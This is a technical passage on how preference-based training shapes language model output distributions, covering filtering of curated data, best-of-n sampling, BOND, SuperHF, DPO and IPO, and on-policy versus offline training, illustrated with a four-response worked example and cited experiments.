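| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.485 | 0 |
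| 1 | 0.390 | 0.330 | 0.210 | 0.070 | 0.617 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.282 | 0.342 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.759 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 0.516 | 0.172 | 1.128 | 0.677 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.709 | 0.236 | 1.348 | 1.370 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.386 | 1.609 |

As β goes to zero, RLHF approaches the same limit. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to this limit for any reference model that gives the best responses positive probability. They also show that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the largest possible e^r. In the first round of the example, this guarantees a gain of 0.161, and the actual gain is 0.27, from 1.90 to 2.17. Progress slows as the variance shrinks. Once C and D dominate, B loses only about a third of its remaining probability per round.

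The number of rounds therefore controls how far the model moves from the starting model, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. When annotators choose from very large sets, t rounds give exactly the RLHF target with β = 1/t.

These results assume that the model learns each round's distribution of winners perfectly. With a finite number of winners, the 3-to-1 ratio between C and D would drift at random, because the preferences don't keep it fixed. If C or D happened to be missing from a round's winners, a model that fitted the data closely might never produce it again.

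Ferbach and colleagues tested repeated filtering on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by simulated choices and retrained the model. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the model collapsed to generating airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the class proportions also became increasingly unequal, although the reward was not designed to favor any class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the filtering amplified that difference.

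Adding data from the original distribution in every round prevented this. The classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before leveling off. In the four-response example, if each round trained on two parts reference data and one part winners, the distribution would settle at about (0.444, 0.310, 0.184, 0.061), with an expected reward of 0.555. This distribution is stable, but its expected reward is lower than after a single round of pure filtering. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) adds that a limited amount of real data is not enough when some of the people choosing are malicious.

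Preferences may also change in response to what the model produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that if exposure to outputs changes preferences, training only on curated outputs leaves only one item, the one that had an initial advantage. C and D would then no longer coexist. If a large enough share of the training data is reference data, training instead reaches the same stable equilibrium from any starting point.

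### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling applies the same kind of filter while the model is in use. The system draws n responses from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Given the scores, this choice is deterministic, unlike that of a Bradley–Terry annotator, who sometimes picks the worse response.

In the example, best-of-n returns A only if all n samples are A, which has probability 0.5^n. All samples are A or B with probability 0.8^n, so it returns B with probability 0.8^n − 0.5^n. C and D share the remaining probability in a ratio of 3 to 1 if the system breaks ties at random. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula for responses with distinct rewards. Best-of-n returns a response y with probability p^n − q^n, where p is the probability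 that a reference sample scores no higher than y and q is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

| n | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from reference | ln n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.390 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.769 | 0.141 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.443 | 0.148 | 1.059 | 0.560 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 1.367 | 1.470 | 1.835 |

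Best-of-2 sampling follows the same formula as the winners' distribution, but uses the consistent judge's win rates of 0.25, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.90 instead of the annotators'. Its expected reward is 0.769, compared with 0.617 for one round of human choices, so the noise in those choices removes more than half of the possible gain.

The expression in the last column is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model, as Beirami and colleagues proved. Researchers had treated it as exact for years. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is accurate when each response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. This is usually true of long, open-ended answers but not of short factual ones. For the question "What is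 the capital of France?", the bound was already loose at n of about 20. Published comparisons that relied on the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-n moves from the reference model, which made the method look worse than it was.

### The best trade of win rate against divergence

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) asks which distribution has the highest win rate against the reference model π0 at a given KL divergence from it. The paper uses win rate on the view that one can learn only how responses rank from preferences, so the scale of the reward is arbitrary. Under its assumptions, including that no single response has appreciable probability, the best distribution is proportional to π0(y) · e^(c·Q(y)), where Q(y) is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y, and c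 sets the KL divergence.

Best-of-n samples from a different distribution, but its win rate of n/(n + 1) is within one percentage point of the optimum at the same divergence. The gap is largest at n = 2, where it wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimum wins about 67.6%. Beirami and colleagues show that n/(n + 1) is only an upper bound when responses can repeat or tie. In the example, best-of-4 wins 77.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half, which is below the bound of 80%.

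Beirami and colleagues also studied a simpler alternative, which keeps sampling until a response reaches a chosen reward threshold. In the example, setting the threshold at C's reward would produce exactly the distribution (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25), and each response would take an average of five samples. This method has a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence than best-of-n, but it raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

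An RLHF target and a best-of-n distribution can have nearly the same divergence and win rate but assign different probabilities to responses. In the example, best-of-4 and the RLHF target for β = 0.5 have divergences of 0.560 and 0.561, and their win rates with a consistent judge are 77.3% and 77.2%. The RLHF target has the higher expected reward, 1.075 against 1.059, because it maximizes expected reward at its divergence. It assigns probabilities of 0.102 to A and 0.245 to B, while best-of-4 assigns them 0.063 and 0.347.

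The difference comes from the implied reward, as it did for human choices. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) shows that best-of-n is the RLHF target for β = 1/(n − 1) and a reward equal to the logarithm of the response's quantile, plus a correction for repeated samples. Because a quantile is a rank, stretching the original scores without changing their order leaves this reward the same. The logarithm makes differences among bad responses count for much more than differences among excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises the reward by 2.30, but moving from the 99th to the 99.9th raises it by only 0.009. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n harder to exploit when the reward model is faulty.

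Other results relate best-of-n to the RLHF target for the original reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified class of models, that the two become equivalent as responses grow longer, provided that n grows exponentially with their length. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses strong assumptions to derive an approximation in which β is roughly proportional to 1/√(ln n), so increasing n from 10 to 100 strengthens the optimization only modestly. This differs from β = 1/(n − 1) because that formula applies to a different reward.

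### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses for every one it returns, so several teams have trained models to produce similar output from a single sample. The obvious method, often called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is to fine-tune on the selected responses, which minimizes the forward KL divergence to the best-of-n distribution. Dong and colleagues used it in 2023, and Meta used it that year to train Llama 2.

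In the ideal case the method gives the correct result, but it has performed poorly in later comparisons. Gui and colleagues found that it improved only marginally on the reference model, and they describe it as data-inefficient. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) could not reach a good balance of reward and divergence with it in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*.

Amini and colleagues instead minimized reverse KL, using PPO on samples from the model being trained. They ranked each response by comparing its score with those of samples from the reference model. Their first test used a GPT-2 model that continued movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They compared four training methods by the share of points each produced on the frontier, which consisted of models that no other model beat on both performance and divergence. Their method produced half the points on each of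 two frontiers, one for win rate and one for reward, while PPO with the ordinary RLHF objective produced 4% of one and 33% of the other. Best-of-n itself did better than any of the trained models.

BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, combines both directions of KL. On a summarization task with n = 8, an equal mixture of the two brought the model close to best-of-n in both directions. It raised the reward quantiles about as much as reverse KL alone did, and more than forward KL alone did.

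BOND also avoids large values of n by repeatedly applying best-of-n with a small n. Taking the best of two samples from a best-of-2 distribution gives a best-of-4 distribution, and M repetitions give best-of-2^M. The practical version compares each new response with two samples from a slowly updated copy of the model. If the response is worse than both, its reward is −ln 16, and otherwise the reward is zero. A median response is worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4 = ln 0.5, which is the logarithm of its quantile, 0.5.

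When Sessa and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, BOND balanced reward and divergence better than ordinary RLHF did at any of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. Google used BOND for the Gemma 1.1 models. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the target, because it compared complete training recipes and the BOND recipe included a moving reference point that the RLHF runs lacked.

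### SuperHF: supervised updates in place of PPO

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, tested whether RLHF needs reinforcement learning once it has a reward model. Their method samples a batch of responses from the current model, typically 16 per prompt, keeps the best one according to the reward model and takes a supervised training step on it. It then samples again from the updated model. A penalty keeps the model near the reference model, but in the opposite direction from RLHF's. The loss is

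KL(selected responses ‖ π) + β · KL(π0 ‖ π).

Mukobi and colleagues motivate this loss with the Bayesian account of RLHF, but its target differs from RLHF's. If the penalty covers whole responses, the loss is smallest when the model is a weighted average of the distribution of selected responses and the reference model, with weights 1 and β. Ferbach and colleagues analyze the same mixture of filtered and reference data. With β = 0.35, a value from the SuperHF experiments, 26% of the mixture is reference data, and repeated best-of-16 selection would settle at about (0.130, 0.078, 0.594, 0.198) in the example. Bad responses keep at least 26% of their original probability, whereas under the RLHF target their probability falls exponentially as β shrinks. At a similar divergence, A would have a probability of only 0.05 under the RLHF target.

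The SuperHF experiments started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and from versions of it fine-tuned on instructions or on 49,516 preferred responses. Training prompts came from five datasets, and the team used a second reward model to measure reward on 1,000 held-out prompts. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, SuperHF reached a significantly higher reward than PPO-based RLHF, and both beat best-of-16. Starting from the base model, SuperHF improved the reward, but RLHF did not.

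SuperHF was also easier to tune. In a sweep of 100 training runs, 37% of the RLHF runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward, compared with 85% of the SuperHF runs. These percentages depend on which settings the team tried. With the best settings fixed, the two methods were about equally stable across 20 random seeds. A SuperHF training run took about six times as long as an RLHF run, though the team had spent months tuning RLHF.

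Without the penalty, SuperHF reached its highest rewards but gave very similar answers to different prompts. With β = 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the similarity between answers was almost the same as in the base model. SuperHF also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the instruction-tuned model had a mean squared calibration error of 0.0081, which fell to 0.0050 after SuperHF and rose to 0.0102 after RLHF.

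GPT-4's preference judgments were less clear. Among eight models, the instruction-tuned model trained with SuperHF had the highest overall rating, but it lost head to head against the model fine-tuned only on preferred responses. That model lost to a third, which lost to the SuperHF model. So fine-tuning only on preferred responses was a fairly strong baseline, and GPT-4's preferences formed a cycle, which no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce.

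SuperHF probably does better than supervised training did in the best-of-n studies because it draws new samples after every update, while ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps learning from the reference model's responses. The studies also differ in tasks and models, so they don't establish this explanation. They do suggest that a supervised loss can replace PPO if the training data are regularly resampled from the current model.

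### Fine-tuning on curated data as reinforcement learning

More recent work describes fine-tuning on selected data as a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose that the reward R(y) is 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for all others. Since x ≥ 1 + ln x for any positive x,

Σ π(y) · R(y) ≥ Σ π0(y) · R(y) · (1 + ln [π(y)/π0(y)]).

The left side is the expected reward. The right side depends on π only through the log-probabilities it assigns to acceptable responses sampled from the reference model, and fine-tuning on those responses maximizes these log-probabilities. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) therefore describe this fine-tuning as maximizing a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective.

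The bound is exact at the reference model and loosens as the model moves away. If only C and D are acceptable, the expected reward and the bound both equal 0.20 at the start. At (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25), the expected reward is 1 but the bound is 0.522. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each example by how much more probable it is under the current model than under the reference model. They report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and results competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes the weighted method as a baseline and finds that its own method trains similarly but performs better in the end.

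Replacing the supervised objective with a tighter bound, which approximates reinforcement learning more closely, removes a source of diversity. The supervised objective is the looser bound, and its single optimum preserves the 3-to-1 ratio of C to D. With exact weights, the objective becomes the expected reward itself, which is the same for every mixture of C and D, so something else would have to maintain the diversity.

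*GFT* (2026) connects supervised training to reinforcement learning by rewriting the gradient of the supervised loss as an average over the model's own samples. Applied to the winners, this gives each response an implicit reward of p_win(y)/π(y). At the start of training, these rewards are 0.78, 1.10, 1.40 and 1.40 for A, B, C and D. They all approach 1 as the model approaches the winners' distribution, whereas an ordinary reward would continue to favor C and D. Supervised training on a fixed set of winners can therefore take the form of reinforcement learning and still stop at the winners' distribution, as in distribution matching.

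### What the rejected responses add

The losing responses follow the distribution 2 · π0(y) · (1 − w(y)), which is (0.61, 0.27, 0.09, 0.03) in the example. A accounts for 61% of the losers and 39% of the winners. Its share of the winners is the largest of any response, so someone who saw only the winners might think it was the best. C accounts for 21% of the winners and 9% of the losers. Without the reference probabilities, one can't tell from the winners alone how good a response is, because its share also depends on how often the model produced it. Bradley–Terry fitting uses both sides of each comparison, so it recovers the full reward gap of 1.386 between C and A.

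Discarding the rejected responses also means that training never directly lowers the probability of bad responses. Their probability falls only because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training without negative examples keeps the model close to the distribution that generated the data, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new samples. However, discarding bad responses keeps the objective bounded. A loss that only lowers their log-probability has no minimum, because it keeps improving as their probabilities approach zero, and the model can fail catastrophically.

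BoNBoN, a method from Gui and colleagues, trains on both the best and the worst of n samples but limits the influence of the worst. It combines ordinary fine-tuning on the best response with a term based on the ratio of the model's probability for the best response to its probability for the worst. For the exact best-of-n distribution, the logarithm of this ratio should exceed its value under the reference model by an average of (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 18.15 for n = 8. This term trains the model toward that value, so it does not push the worst response's probability toward zero indefinitely. On a dialogue dataset with n = 8, BoNBoN had a much higher win rate than other trained methods at a similar change in response length, which the training was not meant to affect.

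Unlike a fixed set of winners, a reward model can also score responses that no annotator has seen. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) investigates why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning often works better than fitting the language model directly to the data. The explanation best supported by the paper's theory and experiments applies to tasks where judging a response is simpler than producing one. In such tasks, a simple reward model is easy to learn from comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search among language models that are optimal for simple rewards. This narrower search needs less preference data than direct fine-tuning.

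## Direct preference optimization: fitting the target without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from both responses in every comparison, and it needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method by inverting the formula for the RLHF target, so that the formula gives the reward for which a given distribution would be best. Engineers can therefore fit the language model to comparisons with the loss they would otherwise use to train a reward model.

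### From the RLHF target to a loss

Taking the logarithm of p_β(y) = π0(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · ln [p_β(y) / π0(y)] + β · ln Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real prompt. But it is the same for all responses to that prompt, and Bradley–Terry depends only on differences in reward, so Z cancels. DPO replaces p_β with the model π in training and puts the difference into the reward-model loss. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred y_w to y_l, the DPO loss is

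−ln σ(β · ln [π(y_w)/π0(y_w)] − β · ln [π(y_l)/π0(y_l)]).

Rafailov and colleagues call β · ln [π(y)/π0(y)] the implicit reward. In the four-response example with β = 1, the RLHF target is (0.263, 0.316, 0.316, 0.105), and the implicit rewards of A, B, C and D are −0.642, 0.051, 0.744 and 0.744. Each is lower than the original reward by ln Z = 0.642, so the gaps between responses are the same as in the original rewards, and the predicted win rates equal the annotators' win rates. No other distribution produces these gaps. For β = 1, the target is also the reference model multiplied by the annotator's distribution and rescaled, which is where the next section starts.

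Rewriting the reward this way doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function, after adding a constant that depends only on the prompt, is the implicit reward of some distribution.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. Suppose C beats A in 80% of their comparisons. At the start, all implicit rewards are zero and every comparison has weight 0.5, so the average push toward C is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, leaving out the common factor β. Once C's implicit reward exceeds A's by 1.386, C's wins have weight 0.2 and A's have weight 0.8, so the average push is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Without the weights, the push would stay at 0.6 throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found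 that an unweighted version can cause the model to degenerate.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

DPO's optimum is the RLHF target if annotators' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards, the model being trained can represent the target, and the comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through other responses. Under these conditions, the optimum doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses or how often each pair appears in the data. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners, by contrast, fits their distribution, which depends on both.

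DPO and RLHF with an ordinary reward model both assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so violations of that assumption don't by themselves distinguish the two methods. Suppose annotators prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, each 80% of the time, and judge the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are then equal, so both methods keep the relative probabilities of these responses the same as in the reference model, even though the annotators had a clear preference in every pair.

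### Comparisons that leave responses unconnected

Now suppose that annotators compare only A with B and C with D. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when B is 1.2 times as probable as A and C is three times as probable as D. The loss doesn't depend on how much total probability each pair has, so all of the following distributions have the same loss.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Expected reward |
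|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% on A and B | 0.436 | 0.524 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.418 |
| Gradient descent from the reference model | 0.362 | 0.434 | 0.153 | 0.051 | 0.584 |
| RLHF target for the true reward | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.803 |
| 10% on A and B | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 1.285 |

The first distribution has a lower expected reward than the reference model's 0.485. The second row assumes that each response has its own adjustable score. DPO then adds to B's score exactly what it subtracts from A's, so the starting point determines what the DPO objective leaves unspecified. In a real network, responses share parameters, and the outcome depends on how training on one response changes the others.

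This is the usual situation, because annotators typically compare only two of the huge number of possible responses to a prompt. If they compared only A and C, a model with probabilities of 0.010 for A and 0.012 for C would fit the data perfectly while assigning the other 97.8% of its probability to responses nobody had compared.

The same comparisons also give a reward model no information about how C compares with A. But once the reward model assigns a finite reward to every response, RLHF has a single target, and the KL penalty applies to whatever the language model produces. Swamy and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Song and colleagues that makes this difference precise. Offline methods such as DPO, which train on a fixed dataset, need comparisons that cover everything the language model could generate, while on-policy methods can work with less coverage because they measure the penalty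 on the model's own samples.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes. When pairs are sampled from the reference model, 9.5% compare D with a different response. When they are sampled from the RLHF target for β = 1, this rises to 18.8%, and direct comparisons of C with D rise from 1.5% to 6.6% of pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes a version of DPO that repeatedly samples and labels new batches in this way. It proves a lower bound for every offline learner that samples only from the starting model, and finds an exponential separation between the on-policy and offline methods in how much poor coverage hurts them.

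### Preferences without disagreement, and IPO

If annotators compare only A and C and choose C every time, the DPO loss, like the reward-model loss, keeps falling as the gap between the rewards of C and A widens. DPO's implicit rewards can move apart without limit only if A's probability goes to zero. This is true for every β, although a larger β changes how fast that happens. Other comparisons can keep the best-fitting gap finite even if A never beats C directly, as when A sometimes beats B and B sometimes beats C.

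Such chains of wins are rare in practice, because most datasets contain one judgment per pair and rarely include the same response in more than one pair. With a single judgment, almost every pair looks unanimous, including pairs on which annotators would have split 60 to 40. Only the network's limited ability to fit each pair separately and the decision to stop training then keep probabilities away from zero.

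*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues) traces the problem to converting pairwise preferences into rewards. RLHF makes two approximations: that a score for each response can replace preferences between pairs, and that a reward model fitted to those scores remains accurate on new responses from the policy. DPO avoids only the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is the log-odds of the preference. A win rate of 99% gives a gap of 4.595, but a win rate of 100% gives an infinite gap, which no finite KL penalty can balance.

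Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a general objective in which one can choose how preference probabilities become rewards. The log-odds give RLHF and DPO as special cases. Using the probability itself gives identity preference optimization (IPO), whose objective *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes as a win rate with a KL penalty. In the notation used here, it is to maximize

E[P(y beats y′)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0),

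where y comes from the model and y′ from a fixed distribution of competitors. This has the form of the RLHF objective with the win rate w(y) as the reward, so its optimum is proportional to π0(y) · e^(w(y)/β). Win rates lie between 0 and 1, and no pair's odds can therefore change by a factor of more than e^(1/β).

IPO trains toward this optimum with a squared error:

(ln [π(y_w)/π0(y_w)] − ln [π(y_l)/π0(y_l)] − 1/(2β))².

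If the data contain only comparisons between C and A, and raters always chose C, the loss is smallest when the odds of C against A have grown by a factor of e^(1/(2β)). That factor is 1.65 for β = 1 and 148 for β = 0.1, so β again controls how far the model moves.

The table below compares the optima for β = 1, assuming that annotators judge every pair. Noisy annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. Consistent annotators always choose the response with the higher reward and split evenly between C and D. For IPO, the competing responses come from the reference model.

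| Method | Annotators | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Noisy | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| DPO | Consistent | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| IPO | Noisy | 0.445 | 0.313 | 0.182 | 0.061 |
| IPO | Consistent | 0.376 | 0.336 | 0.216 | 0.072 |

With consistent annotators, DPO reaches the distribution that RLHF approaches as its penalty vanishes, even though β is still 1, while IPO's distribution hardly changes. But IPO also has a different target from RLHF when annotators are noisy, and that target depends on the competitors, as the distribution of winners did. Song and colleagues' requirement applies to IPO too, so IPO doesn't fix poor coverage. The original paper's evidence that IPO is better than DPO comes from illustrative examples, so the case for IPO is mainly theoretical.

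### When the model cannot represent the target

RLHF minimizes reverse KL from the model to the target. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO corresponds to minimizing forward KL to the same target. A model that cannot represent the target would therefore tend, under DPO, to spread its probability over the whole target, including the regions between the target's modes, where responses may be poor.

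If annotators choose C over A 80% of the time, the average DPO loss on that pair equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the annotators' choice probabilities (0.2 for A, 0.8 for C) to those implied by the model. This is a forward KL because the average is over the annotators' choices.

The background section's example, with target (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45) and uniform and peaked models, shows when DPO agrees with forward KL. If the reference model is uniform, β is 1, and annotators judge all six pairs equally often, the average DPO loss is 0.693 for the uniform model and 0.706 for the peaked one, (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). DPO therefore selects the uniform model, as forward KL does, whereas RLHF selects the peaked one. But if annotators never compare the two good responses with each other, the peaked model's loss falls to 0.552 and DPO selects it, even though the target and both models'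 forward KL are unchanged. For pairwise data, forward KL minimization is therefore only a useful approximation of what DPO does.

Ji and colleagues propose efficient exact optimization (EXO), which keeps the fixed samples but reverses the divergence. For each prompt, EXO takes several responses from the reference model and converts their rewards into shares that sum to one. It does the same with the implicit rewards of the model being trained, then minimizes the reverse KL between the two sets of shares. They prove that, with enough samples, this moves the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning would, and they report better results than with DPO or PPO. They prefer reverse KL because it captures the target's main modes. Dymetman's experiment with three-token sequences is a reason for caution, because the model closest in reverse KL produced almost nothing except one valid sequence.

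### Does on-policy training do better than DPO?

The first comparisons favored DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews positively, and across 22 training runs DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at each KL divergence, even when PPO used the true reward. Both methods nominally optimize the same objective, so the difference must come from how well they optimize it. The preference labels came from a classifier that always chose the more positive review, so DPO's exact optimum would have been degenerate, but the models evidently stopped well short of it. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written references about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

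Later studies mostly found the opposite. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industry and open-source comparisons in which on-policy methods outperform offline ones. They find this puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons used to fit it, and sampling from the language model adds none. They also prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optima if reward models and language models can represent the same set of rewards and the language models can represent the unrestricted optima.

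They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. Every run used the DPO loss and the same settings, so only the training data differed. They also fitted a reward model to the same human comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint as the language model. For on-policy DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current model, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new preference pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones. The figures are win rates in percent, from three random seeds.

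| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| On-policy DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| On-policy DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

On-policy training added 4 to 10 percentage points without any new human judgments. In an earlier version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues also checked that a round of on-policy DPO improved the underlying objective, likelihood of the data plus a KL penalty, so the gain did not come only from producing outputs that GPT-4o prefers.

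Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples help by making optimization easier. They also tested whether reward models benefit more than language models from varied data. When all the training pairs came from the supervised model, with GPT-4o as annotator, on-policy training still raised the offline DPO model's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend on varied data.

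The separate reward model did predict preferences better. On held-out comparisons, the smaller model's validation likelihood was 0.593 for a separate reward model, 0.567 for a language model whose log-probability served as the reward, and 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. The ranking was the same when the team used each to select the best of many samples.

They prefer the explanation that judging a response is simpler than producing one, which makes a reward model easier to learn than a good language model. This is supported by an experiment in which a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter language model about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did.

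If this explanation is right, on-policy training should lose its advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. For two-word summaries, on-policy training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary that the model couldn't see. On-policy training left this score essentially unchanged, at 0.352 compared with 0.354, and a second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358.

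Neither test rules out coverage as the cause. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model has no access to the reference summary and may be inaccurate, in which case training on its judgments would not help under any explanation. Swamy and colleagues argue against a coverage explanation partly because all their runs used the same loss and regularization. But on-policy samples also improve coverage of the responses the model is likely to produce, so coverage can still differ between runs that use the same loss. They acknowledge that they cannot conclusively rule out the other factors. Both mechanisms may well contribute, but one summarization task is not enough to determine how much each does.

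#### Models that do better with fixed data

On-policy data is not always the better choice. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either fixed responses from the UltraFeedback dataset or samples from the current model. The preference model PairRM labeled both kinds of data, so differences between human and automatic labels could not affect the result. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark.

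| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama-3, which had already had extensive preference training, always gained more from its own samples and reached 44.5% after two on-policy rounds. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, needed fixed data first. Phi-2 did better with fixed data throughout, though the differences are too small to support a strong conclusion.

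Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. A model first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality responses to refine what it already does. The proposal would be hard to refute if the stage were decided only afterwards, so they also developed an algorithm that identifies the stage by estimating whether the fixed data or the model's own output is closer to the distribution implied by the preference labels. The two-stage account fits the coverage argument reasonably well, because a weak model's own samples may contain few good responses, and labels for those samples then give little information about where the target has most of its probability.

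PairRM judged both datasets, so their experiment doesn't measure the value of a reward model itself. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) addresses that question with controlled experiments, and finds that explicit reward modeling is a substantial factor in the advantage of methods that keep generating new data. It also finds, in theory and in experiments, that training on a reward model's preference probabilities works better than training on a winner and a loser. The four-response example suggests one reason. If a reward model labels the pair A and C with an 80% preference for C, the DPO loss reaches its minimum at a gap of 1.386, but if the label is a single recorded win for C, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. An offline method can therefore get some of the benefit of a reward model without reinforcement learning.

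## Reading comparisons as evidence of the annotator's own distribution

With β = 1, the RLHF target is the reference model multiplied by e^r and rescaled. Dumoulin and colleagues interpret e^r, scaled to sum to one, as the annotator's own distribution. If annotators choose according to a certain rule, fitting a reward model estimates that distribution. The reward model would then describe which responses to produce and how often, without any reward maximization.

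### Reward modeling as density estimation

An annotator who follows the Luce choice rule picks a over b with probability

P(a beats b) = p*(a) / (p*(a) + p*(b)),

where p* is a distribution over all responses to the prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with p* in place of e^r, and the only difference is that p* must sum to one. In the four-response example the values of e^r sum to 11, so p* is (1/11, 2/11, 4/11, 4/11).

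| Distribution | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Winners of pairs from the reference model | 0.390 | 0.330 | 0.210 | 0.070 |
| RLHF target, β = 1 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Annotator's distribution p* | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.364 | 0.364 |

C and D are equally probable under p*, because p* doesn't depend on the reference model. If the reference model gave all four responses the same probability, the RLHF target for β = 1 would equal p*.

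The idea comes from a 2007 psychology study in which Sanborn and Griffiths showed people a current item and a proposed alternative, and kept whichever one they chose. Suppose an annotator does this with the four responses, and the alternative is always one of the other three, picked at random. If the current item is A 9.1% of the time and C 36.4% of the time, moves from A to C (0.091 × 1/3 × 0.8) are exactly as frequent as moves from C to A (0.364 × 1/3 × 0.2). The same balance holds for every other pair, so in the long run the current item is a sample from p*.

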